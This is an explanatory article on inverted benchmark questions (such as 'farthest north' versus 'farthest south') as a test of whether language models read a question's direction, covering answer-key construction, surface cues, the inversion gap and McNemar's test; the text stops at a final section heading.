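# Inverted questions as a test of whether language models understand what they are asked

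## What an inverted question tests

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Researchers usually test a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. An inverted question is a benchmark question reworded so that its correct answer changes in a known way. For example, "which is heaviest" becomes "which is lightest", or "is it true that" becomes "is it false that". Researchers give the same model both wordings and compare its scores. A model that does well on one wording and badly on the other may be answering from familiar words and ignoring the part of the question that changed.

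### Benchmarks, accuracy and chance

Each question in a benchmark is called a test item. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice, so the model picks one of several listed answers and a computer can mark the result. In its guide for outside evaluators, *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to define the ability they want to measure before they test it. The network calls this ability the measurement construct, which is something abstract, such as mathematical reasoning, that no test observes directly. Understanding is also a construct, so test items give only indirect evidence of it.

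Accuracy is the share of items that a model answers correctly. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular items in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators often use the same figure for both. If a benchmark always asks in one direction, a high score doesn't show how well the model would do when asked the other way.

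An accuracy figure also needs to be compared with the chance level, the accuracy that random guessing would reach. This is 25% with four options and 50% with two. A score of 30% on four-option items is only five percentage points above chance, so it shows very little.

Researchers often produce items in bulk from a template, a sentence with blanks that they fill with different words. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a widely used tool for this. One of its templates has the form "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]", and the tool fills it with every combination from three word lists to produce sentences such as "I didn't love the food". Researchers generate many items because a handful can miss a failure, for instance when a model handles some forms of negation but not others. Templates suit inverse questions well because adding a blank for the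 direction word produces both versions. With 20 cities to draw from, the template "Which of these cities is farthest [north/south]?" gives 4,845 different lists of four, and so 9,690 questions.

### Four cities, two questions

One of those items is "Which of these cities is farthest north: Oslo, Paris, Rome, Cairo?" The answer is Oslo. The inverse question replaces "north" with "south", and the answer becomes Cairo. Anyone who reads the question and knows roughly where the four cities are gets both right.

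A model can answer "Oslo" without doing that. If training has linked lists like this one with their northernmost city, the model will answer "Oslo" to both the original question and its inverse, and only the first answer will be right. That link could form if text that compares cities by latitude mentions the north more often. The table shows how several ways of answering would score over many such lists with the options shuffled.

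| Way of answering | "Farthest north" | "Farthest south" |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at random | 25% | 25% |
| Always take the first option | 25% | 25% |
| Use the direction word, but know nothing about the cities | 25% | 25% |
| Always name the northernmost city | 100% | 0% |
| Use the direction word and know the map | 100% | 100% |

The fixed habit and the competent reader score the same on the "north" questions, but the inverted questions separate them completely. The habit scores far below chance there, which means that something systematic is steering the model to the wrong answer. The three rows at 25% show that when a model has no knowledge of the subject, neither version of the question reveals how it reads.

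A rule that ignores the direction word gives both questions the same answer. Because their correct answers differ, that answer can be right for at most one of them. Over a whole set of pairs, the rule's accuracies on the two questions therefore cannot add up to more than 100%, except by luck. A model that never uses the word "south" could score 90% and 10%, but not 90% and 70%. The test works without knowing which habit the model has picked up.

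That last point matters in practice because the habits are hard to list in advance. A surface cue is a word or pattern that lets a model pick an answer without using the meaning of the question, and multiple-choice questions contain many of them. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) studied one of the simplest, how common each option is in ordinary text. A test-taker with no idea of the answer might well choose Paris over Tallinn and Antananarivo. The researchers retrieved passages related to each set of options, leaving out the question, and counted which option each passage most resembled. Always choosing the option most prevalent in Wikipedia beat random guessing by up to 9.0% on university exams in biopsychology and immunopharmacology and on a set of science questions.

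Language models can do much better than that without seeing the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, showed 12 models only the answer options. All of them scored well above random guessing, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a benchmark of grade-school science. Some of their strategies were crude. One model, for example, chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number on the list. But the models often tried to reconstruct the missing question in their written reasoning, and on ARC the reconstruction matched the real question in 83% of the cases that ended in a right answer, against 9% of those that ended in a wrong one. Balepur and colleagues therefore object to treating every such success as a shallow trick, and they have a point, because working out what a list of options is for takes some knowledge. The strategy still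 has trouble with inverse pairs. The options "Oslo, Paris, Rome, Cairo" may suggest a question about latitude, but a model can't tell from them whether the answer should be the northernmost city or the southernmost.

A cue can be a grammatical pattern as well as a word. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) examines grammatical patterns that models come to associate with a subject area. Its test sentences keep the same sequence of parts of speech but replace the words with synonyms, then antonyms ("Common knowledge suggests" becomes "Common ignorance suggests"), and finally nonsense about Jell-O. If a model's answer stays the same throughout, the model is probably responding to the grammatical pattern.

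### Why a paraphrase cannot do the same job

Testers have long changed the wording of questions, mostly by paraphrasing, which keeps the answer the same. For example, "Which of these cities lies nearest the North Pole?" still has the answer Oslo. An inversion reverses the question's polarity, or direction, by swapping "most" for "least", "true" for "false", or "is" for "is not", so the answer must change. Ribeiro and colleagues built the same distinction into CheckList, borrowing from software engineering. Its invariance tests make a change that should not affect the output, such as swapping one place name for another in an airline review, while its directional expectation tests make a change that should move the output in a known way.

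Paraphrase tests do find real faults. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions from four benchmarks of facts and mathematics and tested 13 models on them, up to GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3. They checked by machine, and by hand on a sample, that the rewordings kept the original meaning. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points, but many individual answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On one set of factual questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 2.3 points, yet for 21.8% of the questions its grade on the original wording differed from its most common grade across the rewordings.

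A paraphrase test cannot detect a model that is stable for the wrong reason. The model that links the list with "Oslo" answers "Oslo" to every paraphrase of the "north" question. Its answers are all consistent and correct, so it would score as the most reliable model in the study.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when models choose to act, asked 16 models whether using a tool would be a wise choice. All 16 leaned towards No, the cautious answer, and at least 15 still did under each of five rephrasings with the same polarity. The study then reversed the polarity, asking, for example, whether the action would be unwise or a mistake. Five models stayed cautious by changing their answers. They had answered Yes to "wise" on 19–36% of questions, and they answered Yes to the reversed wordings on 75–90%. Four others, three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B, reversed their apparent position.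 Their caution under the earlier wordings had been largely a preference for the answer No, which the five same-polarity rephrasings had failed to expose.

*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, using models that simulate people's opinions. A model's answers contradict each other if its figures for "true" and "false" do not add up to one. In every model tested, with or without relevant evidence visible, swapping "true" for "false" produced larger inconsistencies on average than a matched paraphrase did. Most individual pairs were still consistent. With the evidence visible, 215 of 288 Qwen pairs and 210 of 288 Llama pairs added up to exactly one.

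Earlier work also edited test items to change their answers. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small edits by hand that kept the original's surface cues but changed the correct label. In one item, "Should uniforms be worn at school" became "Should uniforms be banned at school", so that an argument against the first claim became an argument for the second. Across ten datasets, model performance fell by up to 25%. They concluded that benchmarks have systematic gaps. In a well-known collection of sentence pairs, for example, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear where one sentence follows from the other, so a model can do well by detecting these words. Inverted questions are a narrower and more mechanical version of this approach, because the edit always reverses polarity.

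A good test includes paraphrases as well as inverted questions, because a model could pass on inversions alone by learning that a word like "not" means "give a different answer", without working out what the sentence now asks. Ribeiro and colleagues report results that seem to fit this pattern for RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, which had to judge whether two questions ask the same thing. It made no errors on pairs where a plain "not" made the difference, such as becoming a biased person and becoming a person who is not biased. But it failed on 88.6% of pairs where "not" and an antonym cancelled out, as in "a positive person" and "a person who is not negative". A rule that treats any "not" as a difference would produce much the same results.

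Current models still miss reversals in at least some settings. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, inserted a negation into questions that a model had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Eight models repeated their original answer in 37–71% of cases, with about 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident of it, although knowing the capital ought to make it easier to rule out. These questions are open-ended. Any city but Madrid would be correct, so the test can check only whether the model drops its original answer. Hardly anyone would ask such a question, and answering "Madrid" is easier to excuse than naming Oslo as the southernmost of four cities.

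### The working sense of "understanding"

Research on inverted questions needs a testable definition of understanding. *PROST* (Aroca-Ouellette, Paik and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark of physical reasoning that includes inverted superlatives by design. It uses the definition from *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), in which understanding an utterance means recovering the communicative intent behind it. For a question, that intent is what the asker wants to know.

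Bender and Koller treat meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent a speaker can use it to convey. They treat understanding as getting from e to i. The two questions about cities share nearly all their words but have different intents, so a system that handles them identically has missed at least one of the intents.

The definition also separates understanding from knowledge. Bender and Koller warn against confusing what a speaker intends with what is true of the world. Someone who believes that Rome lies south of Cairo will answer the "south" question wrongly even if they understand it. A single wrong answer is therefore weak evidence about understanding, so researchers look at how accuracy changes between the two wordings.

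Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, however well it scores. Their definition does not depend on this argument, so people who reject the argument can still use the definition. Whether inverse questions measure the recovery of intent is an empirical question. A model might answer an inverse question wrongly because the wording is rare, or correctly because of a cue that nobody has noticed. Gardner and colleagues caution that tests of this kind can reveal a failure but cannot confirm a success.

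## How to write an inverse question with a reliable answer

An inverse question can expose a failure only if its answer key (the list of answers that count as correct) is right. The key is easy to get wrong even when only one word changes. "Which of these has the most legs: a spider, an ant, a dog or a cat?" has one right answer, the spider. Changing "most" to "fewest" makes an equally natural question, but it has two right answers, because the dog and the cat both have four legs. If the key lists only the dog, a model that correctly answers "cat" will be marked wrong.

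### Building a pair

A test writer can build a pair in five steps.

1. Find every word that carries the direction. There may be more than one. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked models to compare pairs of rivers, buildings and other things, and their prompts give the direction twice: "Only state the name of the taller building. Which building is taller?" Changing just one "taller" would leave a prompt that contradicts itself.
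2. Replace the direction and change nothing else, because two reversals cancel out. Tafjord, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *QuaRTz*, give an example based on the rule that taller people are stronger. If Sue is taller than Joe, Sue is stronger. If Sue is shorter than Joe, Sue is weaker. But if the writer also changes the end of the question to ask about Joe, the answer goes back to "stronger".
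3. Work out the new answer from the facts. With two options it is simply the other one. With four, the writer needs to know which item comes last, and a benchmark's own key usually records only which comes first.
4. Check that exactly one option is right. A superlative such as "fewest" presupposes a single item at the end of a ranking, or else a rule for breaking ties, as *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) notes in its instructions for recognizing superlatives. In the example about legs, replacing the cat with a bird solves the problem.
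5. Ask people who did not write the pair to answer both questions. If they do worse on the inverse, the wording may be harder or the key may be wrong, and a model's lower score would then prove little.

Software can do the replacing, but simple rules can introduce unrelated errors. *BLiMPPI* (2026), a benchmark about words such as "any" that normally need a negative setting, used a rule that changed "without" to "with". The rule worked before a noun phrase, but before an "-ing" verb it turned sentences like "She left without saying anything" into "She left with saying anything". The new sentence is ungrammatical because of "with saying", regardless of whether "anything" is acceptable there. A model may reject it for that reason alone.

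### Four ways to turn a question round

The devices that writers use differ most in how many right answers they leave.

| Device | Original question | Inverse question | Right answers to the inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative swap | Which of these four cities is farthest north? | Which of these four cities is farthest south? | One, unless there is a tie |
| Opposite adjective or verb | Which of these two buildings is taller? | Which of these two buildings is shorter? | One, unless there is a tie |
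| Inserted "not" | Which of these four cities is farthest north? | Which of these four cities is not farthest north? | Three |
| Request for the wrong option | Which of these two answers is right? | Which of these two answers is wrong? | One |

#### Swapping a superlative

A superlative inverse, such as "shortest" for "longest", is usually the cleanest choice because the two questions are nearly the same length and have the same number of right answers. The inverse wording may still be less familiar, since people seldom ask how short a river is. Lehmann and colleagues tested this with comparatives like "longer" and "shorter" on ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy tended to be lower when the question asked for the smaller item, but the difference shrank as model size increased and was negligible for the largest Qwen model.

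The swap also changes which item is correct, and the new answer may have different surface cues. The highest mountain on a list is often the most famous, while the lowest may be obscure. Lehmann and colleagues found that models were roughly 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the larger item was also the more popular one. In *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025), scores rose when the researchers lengthened the correct option and fell when they lengthened a wrong one. If the shortest river on a list has the longest name, the swap changes the length of the correct option as well as the polarity of the question.

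Balancing the items deals with much of this. Lehmann and colleagues gave the models every pair in both orders, with three templates for each direction, which makes 12 prompts per pair. To separate the cues, they then selected comparisons in which the larger item was the more popular one exactly half the time, and did the same for which item came first and which had the stronger association with words like "longest". Order mattered most. One small model was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it favored. If a test always listed the larger item first, that preference could look like a difference between "larger" and "smaller". The researchers acknowledge that balancing can't remove a cue that nobody has measured.

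#### Using an opposite adjective or verb

Many pairs of opposites leave a middle ground. A building of ordinary height is neither tall nor short, so the answer to both "Is it tall?" and "Is it short?" is No. Inverting a yes-or-no question reliably requires a pair in which exactly one must be true, such as "odd" and "even" for whole numbers. A comparison also works if two buildings differ in height, because one must then be taller and the other shorter. A writer can also keep the adjective and ask "Is it false that the building is tall?", provided that the facts settle the matter, since a claim can lack support without being false.

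CheckList, the test-writing tool from the previous section, treats this middle ground inconsistently. When it tests whether a model can tell praise from criticism, it sensibly accepts either "positive" or "neutral" for "The food is not poor," because food can be neither poor nor good. But the test that RoBERTa mostly failed counts "a positive person" and "a person who is not negative" as the same. Someone could be neither positive nor negative, so RoBERTa's failure is weaker evidence than it appears.

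*Sensitivity or Criterion?* has the same problem. It reversed "wise" in three ways and averaged the results. An action can be neither wise nor a mistake, so a model that answers No to both has not necessarily contradicted itself. Fewer actions are neither wise nor unwise. Using several opposites makes a test less dependent on any one word, but it doesn't solve this problem if the same actions fall between "wise" and every opposite.

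Replacing a word with its opposite can also change a sentence's length or grammar. In Lehmann and colleagues' templates, "Which river extends further?" becomes "Which river extends a shorter distance?", which is two words longer. One of their questions about peppers mistakenly changes "spicier" to "less spice", which makes the inverse ungrammatical. A model could do worse on that question because of the error, which is a good reason to use more than one template.

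#### Inserting "not"

Adding "not" to a question with several options usually makes the answer key unreliable, because more than one option becomes correct. "Which of these cities is not farthest north: Oslo, Paris, Rome, Cairo?" has three right answers. A writer may mark only Cairo as correct, mistaking "not the northernmost" for "the southernmost". A model that answers "Rome" would then lose a point for a correct answer.

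Accepting all three cities as correct fixes the marking but raises the score expected from random guessing from 25% on the original to 75% on the inverse. A model could therefore score far higher on the inverse without understanding either question. With only two options, both questions have a single correct answer and a chance level of 50%. CheckList does this in items such as "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor. Who is not an actor?" Another solution is to change the mix of options. In PROST, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues replace one breakable object among three sturdy ones with one sturdy object among three breakable ones. The original and its inverse then have different lists of options.

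Adding a negative word doesn't always reverse the answer. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) distinguish several kinds of negation. "They were afraid of the robots" can become "not afraid", "fearless", "seldom afraid" or "not unafraid", which roughly restores the original meaning. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write negated versions of existing test items and paid people to check them. The checkers accepted 73% of the edits. Other checks then established the correct answer to each edited item. The answer had changed in 53% of items about whether a film review was positive, 49% of items about whom a pronoun refers to, and 41% of items about contradictions in a conversation. A program that reversed the answer whenever it added a negation would have been wrong on about half of these items.

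Even when the answer key is right, adding "not" makes the question longer and often odd. In yes-or-no questions, "not" can also be ambiguous, because it may either reverse the question or merely invite agreement, as in "Is Oslo not north of Paris?"

#### Asking for the wrong option

Some questions, such as "Who wrote *Hamlet*?", have no direction word to reverse. A tester can still offer Shakespeare and Marlowe as answers and ask which is wrong. *It's Not Easy Being Wrong* (2023) uses this method to study reasoning by elimination. It starts with two-option questions because a model that calls one option right is committed to calling the other wrong. With four options, three would be wrong, so the inverse question would have several correct replies, which is the same problem as with "not".

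Cutting a four-option question down to two options and asking for the wrong one changes the task more than the other devices do. The model has to work out which answer is right and then report the other one, so a lower score may come from the extra step. Having only two options also makes guessing easier, so the fair comparison is with the model's score on the original question in its two-option form, not with its published benchmark score.

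### How earlier datasets built their pairs

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* traces the idea to a 1946 paper by the psychologist Lee Cronbach and the "balanced key", in which a questionnaire asks about the same content in both polarities, so that a person who agrees with everything contradicts themselves. The method separates what someone thinks about the content from answer bias, a tendency to give one answer, such as Yes, regardless of the question.

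For the 2019 dataset QuaRTz, paid online workers wrote two-option questions about 400 general statements, such as that more rain makes surfaces damper. They reversed the direction of the statement only 10% of the time, so a model could often succeed by matching "more" in the question to "more" in the statement. To correct this, a second group of workers checked each question and then flipped it, so that "More rain causes (A) wetter land (B) drier land" became "Less rain causes", with the same options. The finished set has 1,932 original questions and 1,932 flipped ones.

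Flipping the questions made a large difference to a version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. After training on other science questions, it scored 76.0% on the unflipped questions but 33.2% on the flipped ones, well below the 50% chance level. Training only on the workers' original questions also left performance on the flipped ones below chance, while training on the balanced set brought the two scores close together. Tafjord and colleagues had three people answer a sample of 100 questions, and the three averaged 95.0%. That supports the answer key as a whole, but the average combines flipped and unflipped questions, so it doesn't show whether people found the flipped ones harder.

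Gardner and colleagues had experts write the edits for their 2020 contrast sets. In a dataset of reading questions about numbers and events, the experts changed "shortest" to "longest" and "later" to "earlier". The researchers doubted that rules could do this reliably, since a program usually has to be able to answer a question before it can edit the question to change the answer. They also kept models out of the writing so that the edits wouldn't target one model's weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 would take roughly 17 to 50 hours.

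The researchers then tested themselves on both versions of items from four datasets, with nobody answering items they had written. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 3.0 points on three datasets and by 6.8 points on the fourth, Quoref, which tests whether a reader can track who or what a passage refers to. Because people also did worse on Quoref, some of the model's 15.1-point drop there may come from harder questions rather than a fault in the model.

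A model's knowledge of the world can also affect its answer, so in CheckList, Ribeiro and colleagues put the facts in a short passage about invented people. For example, the passage might say that Jacob is shorter than Kimberly, followed by the question "Who is taller?" Because the passage supplies the facts, a wrong answer can't come from not knowing them. A version of BERT that performed well on a standard reading benchmark failed 67.3% of these items, and it failed all the items in which the passage used a phrase like "more optimistic" and the question used "more pessimistic".

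Names give a model cues even when the people are invented. When the passage stated that a man was not a doctor but a woman was, the model wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. With the roles reversed, it made the corresponding mistake only 3.2% of the time. *BBQ*, a social bias benchmark by Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021), uses opposite questions to study this kind of error directly. Each of its 325 templates describes two people from different groups and comes with a "negative" question based on a stereotype, such as "Who steals things?", and a "non-negative" one, such as "Who never steals things?" The answer options are the two people and a version of "unknown".

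Both questions are necessary because a model might name one group only because its label is common in the training text. Such a model would name the same person both times, while a model that relies on the stereotype would switch. In one template, two students live in a dormitory and nothing indicates whose room is tidier. When asked whose room was sloppy, UnifiedQA, a question-answering model from 2020, picked the obese student 80.1% of the time. When asked whose room was neat, it never picked the obese student and picked the other student 88.9% of the time. Although the result covers only 72 test items, the model's answers clearly followed the polarity of the question. Those choices were still wrong, because the right answer to both questions was "unknown".

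Those dormitory questions have the same correct answer, so they are not an inverse pair in the usual sense. *BBQ* also has longer versions of each scene, which add a sentence or two of detail. With that detail, "unknown" is no longer right, and the two questions have different people as their correct answers. The added detail also makes it safer to use questions that are not exact opposites. A person could fit neither "Who was unable to understand the discussion?" nor "Who had a good understanding of the discussion?", but the longer text describes one person who led the discussion and one who struggled to follow it.

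Parrish and colleagues tested their answer key on people and rewrote any template for which fewer than four out of five agreed with the intended answer. One scene had an overweight person and a thin person discussing their diets, and many people answered "Who fails at dieting?" with the overweight person. After the researchers added to the scene that both had only just started their diets, the template passed. On the final set, individuals chose the intended answer 95.7% of the time. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) applies the same paired format to models that answer questions in Filipino.

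### Conditions for a sound pair

For the comparison between an original question and its inverse to be fair, the pair should meet these conditions:

- Each question has exactly one correct answer, and the two answers differ.
- The opposite is exact for the items in the question, with no ties and no case that falls in between.
- The facts that a reader needs for the inverse are as easy to find or recall as those for the original.
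- The two wordings have the same options and the same chance level, and are as close as possible in length, grammar and familiarity.
- Across the whole set, the correct answers to both versions are equally likely to come first, to be long and to be well known.
- People who did not write the questions score about equally well on both versions.

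## How the accuracy gap is computed and what its size means

The inversion gap is a model's accuracy on the original questions minus its accuracy on their inverses, in percentage points. A model that gets 85% of the "farthest north" questions right and 65% of the "farthest south" questions has a gap of 20 points. The gap is harder to interpret than to compute, because a model that ignores the direction of every question can have the same 20-point gap as one that usually follows it, and a model that often contradicts itself can have a gap of zero.

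### Signed and absolute gaps

The gap is positive when the model does better on the originals and negative when it does better on the inverses. Some studies report the absolute gap, which is the size of the difference without its sign. For a single topic, this loses only the direction. Averages over several topics are more misleading, as this invented example shows.

| Topic | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on inverses | Signed gap | Absolute gap |
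|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight ("heaviest" and "lightest") | 70% | 50% | +20 | 20 |
| Height ("tallest" and "shortest") | 50% | 70% | −20 | 20 |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 0 | 20 |

Readers need the signed gap for each topic, because either average can mislead them. A general weakness with inverse wording would produce a positive gap on both topics. Opposite signs suggest another cause, such as a preference for one familiar object. If the lists often include a microwave that is heavier but shorter than the other objects, a model that favors the microwave will do well on "heaviest" and "shortest" and badly on "lightest" and "tallest". Readers can't distinguish these causes from the average absolute gap of 20 points, and the average signed gap of zero makes it look as if nothing is wrong. For PROST, the physical reasoning benchmark, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues published only the absolute gap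 for each concept and the average of those gaps, so readers can't tell which wording produced higher accuracy.

Absolute gaps also tend to be too large when a topic has few questions. Random error can push a signed gap up or down, but an absolute gap can never fall below zero, so the errors don't cancel. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% on both versions, and a tester asks it 100 unrelated questions of each kind. Luck alone will produce an average absolute gap of 5 to 6 points. The study *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* notes the same upward bias in one of its measures of inconsistency.

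### The four outcomes of a pair

Both kinds of gap are computed from two overall accuracies, which don't show how the model did on each pair. To keep that information, a tester can sort the pairs into four groups.

| | Inverse right | Inverse wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | Both right | Original only |
| **Original wrong** | Inverse only | Neither |

Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in the "both right" group. Those pairs count equally towards accuracy on the originals and the inverses, so they cancel in the subtraction. The inversion gap is therefore the number of "original only" pairs minus the number of "inverse only" pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. Statisticians call "original only" and "inverse only" pairs discordant.

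Here are two invented models, each tested on 100 pairs of two-option questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 55 |
| Original only | 20 | 30 |
| Inverse only | 20 | 10 |
| Neither | 0 | 5 |
| Accuracy on originals | 80% | 85% |
| Accuracy on inverses | 80% | 65% |
| Inversion gap | 0 points | 20 points |
| Pair accuracy | 60% | 55% |

Model A has no gap, yet in 40 of its pairs it answers only one of the two questions correctly. When the questions have two options, this means it chose the same option both times, such as naming the same building as both the taller and the shorter one. Model B also has 40 such pairs, so the two models give contradictory answers equally often. Their gaps differ because Model B's repeated answer is usually correct for the original question, while Model A's is correct for the original in half of these pairs and for the inverted question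 in the other half.

A model can give the same answer to a question and its inversion without misreading the direction. With two options per question, Model A might know the answers to 60 pairs and choose the first option for both questions in the other 40. If the first option is the right answer to the original half the time, Model A gets both questions right in 60 pairs, only the original right in 20, only the inversion right in 20, and both wrong in none. With four options, a model can get one question right and the other wrong without contradicting itself. For example, it might name Oslo as the northernmost city and Rome as the southernmost when Cairo is on the list, which is a mistake in geography. A tester has to look at the answers themselves to distinguish this from naming Oslo twice.

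Pair accuracy has a similar weakness, because it depends on both knowing the facts and reading the question correctly. Model B got both questions wrong in five pairs. With only two options, it must have changed its answer when the question was inverted, so it probably read both questions correctly but had the facts backwards. Pair accuracy doesn't distinguish these pairs from other failures. It also has a lower chance level than ordinary accuracy, since independent guesses would get both questions right in 25% of pairs with two options and about 6% with four.

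If a study gives only the two accuracies, readers can work out limits for pair accuracy. It is at most the lower of the two accuracies and at least their sum minus 100%. For a model that scores 80% on both versions, pair accuracy is between 60% and 80%. Model A is at the bottom of that range. A model at the top would have 80 pairs with both right, 20 with both wrong, and no discordant pairs.

Real models can also have a small average gap without answering consistently. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) uses a signed gap called polarity sensitivity, which is the fall in accuracy from affirmative to negated yes-or-no questions, averaged over valid and invalid inferences. Two models had a gap of about −1 point for different reasons. Qwen3-0.6B answered Yes to most questions, which is right about half the time for either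 wording, while Llama 3.1 8B scored close to chance in every condition. The paper therefore also reports a competence floor, the lower of a model's accuracies on questions whose answer is Yes and questions whose answer is No.

Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, found something similar when they changed the order of the options instead of the direction of the question. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. When they asked the model to reason before answering, the standard deviation of its accuracy across answer positions fell from 5.6 points to 0.8. Its preference for particular positions had largely averaged out, but reordering the options still changed its answer to 53% of the questions, compared with 55% before.

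### Testing whether a gap could be luck

Any set of pairs is a sample, so a model with no true gap will still show a small one on most tests. The usual check is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It starts by supposing that the model is equally accurate on both wordings. Each discordant pair is then as likely to be "original only" as "inverse only", like the toss of a fair coin. The test measures how far the actual split is from even:

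statistic = (original only − inverse only)² ÷ (original only + inverse only)

For Model B the statistic is (30 − 10)² ÷ 40, which is 10. Comparing 10 with a standard reference curve, the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, gives a p-value of about 0.002. If the model had no true gap, a split at least this uneven would turn up in about two tests out of 1,000. For Model A the statistic is zero, so the test gives no evidence of a difference between the wordings. The test isn't designed to measure the 40 contradictions.

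The formula leaves out the "both right" and "neither" pairs because, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, pairs with matching results carry no information about a difference. So the two accuracies alone are not enough to run the test. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) gives an example in which two systems score 99.7% and 99.6% on 10,000 items. If the discordant items split 11 to 1, the formula above gives a p-value of about 0.004, which is strong evidence of a difference. If they split 25 to 15, both accuracies stay the same but the p-value is about 0.11.

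#### How many pairs are enough

Whether a gap is statistically significant depends on the number of pairs as well as the size of the gap. If Model B had answered only 20 pairs in similar proportions (11, 6, 2 and 1), its gap would still be 20 points, but the statistic would be 2 and the p-value about 0.16. When about 40% of pairs are discordant, as they are for both invented models, a tester needs roughly 75 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 20 points at the 5% significance level. A true gap of 10 points requires about 310 pairs, and a gap of 5 points about 1,250.

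A p-value doesn't show how large the gap might be, so the software library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which compares test results, also reports an interval. The interval is calculated from the difference within each pair, which is 1 for "original only", −1 for "inverse only" and 0 otherwise. For Model B, the 95% interval runs from about 8 to 32 points. For Model A, it runs from about −12 to 12, so 100 pairs are too few to rule out a modest gap in either direction.

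Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using paired differences when two models answer the same questions. The models usually get the same questions wrong, and accounting for this narrows the interval. With inverse pairs, pairing can widen the interval instead, because a model that tends to choose the same option for both questions will tend to get one right and the other wrong. Model A's correct interval, which uses pairing, is slightly wider than the unpaired one.

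#### Which version of the test to use

McNemar's test has several versions, which can give different results when there are few discordant pairs. The formula above is an approximation. An exact version calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly, and a "continuity correction" adjusts the approximation to bring it closer to the exact result. Chandrahas's library uses the exact version for fewer than 25 discordant pairs and the corrected formula otherwise.

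Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against both choices. They compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs and found the exact and corrected tests too strict. At a nominal 5% level, the exact test's false positive rate was below 4% in every scenario, and it missed more real differences as a result. The plain formula's rate was above 5% fairly often but never above 5.4%. They recommend either the plain formula or a "mid-p" version of the exact test, which is less strict.

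The choice of version makes little difference for Model B, whose p-value is between 0.001 and 0.003 in all four. It matters more in one of Fagerland and colleagues' medical examples, where eight discordant pairs split 7 to 1. The plain formula gives a p-value of 0.034, the mid-p version 0.039 and the exact test 0.070. A tester who picks a version after seeing these numbers could report whichever conclusion they prefer.

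#### When the pairs are truly matched

The test needs each original question to have its own inverse about the same things. "Which of these four cities is farthest north?" and "Which of these four cities is farthest south?" are matched if the four cities are the same. If the inverse questions use other cities, there is no reason to pair a particular original with a particular inverse, and the tester should compare the two accuracies as separate samples. PROST's questions about weight and height are matched, but those about breaking are not, because the mix of objects changes.

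McNemar's test compares two measurements on the same subjects, so it can compare one model's answers to two wordings of a question. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, apply it to changes that should not affect the answer, such as replacing the horses in a well-known racing puzzle with bunnies. GPT-4 and Claude solved the original and failed the altered version significantly more often than the reverse. The test also works for inverse questions because it uses only whether each answer is right or wrong. Jiang and colleagues treat equal performance as what a "genuine reasoner" would show, but equal performance is weak evidence of genuine reasoning because Model A would easily pass this test.

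The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, which is rarely true of items from a template. Each city appears in 969 of the lists built from 20 cities in the first section, so a model that misplaces one city may make hundreds of related mistakes. Repeating questions with the options in a different order causes the same problem. If a tester entered each of Model B's pairs four times, the statistic would rise from 10 to 40 without any new information.

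Miller's solution is a "clustered" standard error, which allows for related answers within a group of questions. On DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the simple one. A confidence interval that ignored the grouping would have been about a third as wide as it should be.

A tester who checks many models or topics will find some differences by luck. Among 20 models with no true gap, one on average will have a p-value below 0.05. Jiang and colleagues correct for this, and Chandrahas's library offers corrections too. In a demonstration, Chandrahas compared nine models' published MMLU scores. After correction for all 36 comparisons, three of the eight differences between neighbors in the ranking were not significant, even though the benchmark has 14,042 questions. Chandrahas had to treat the scores as separate samples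 because the results for individual questions were not public. A paired test might have found more differences, which is a good reason for studies of inverse questions to publish their results pair by pair.

### Why gaps shrink near the ceiling

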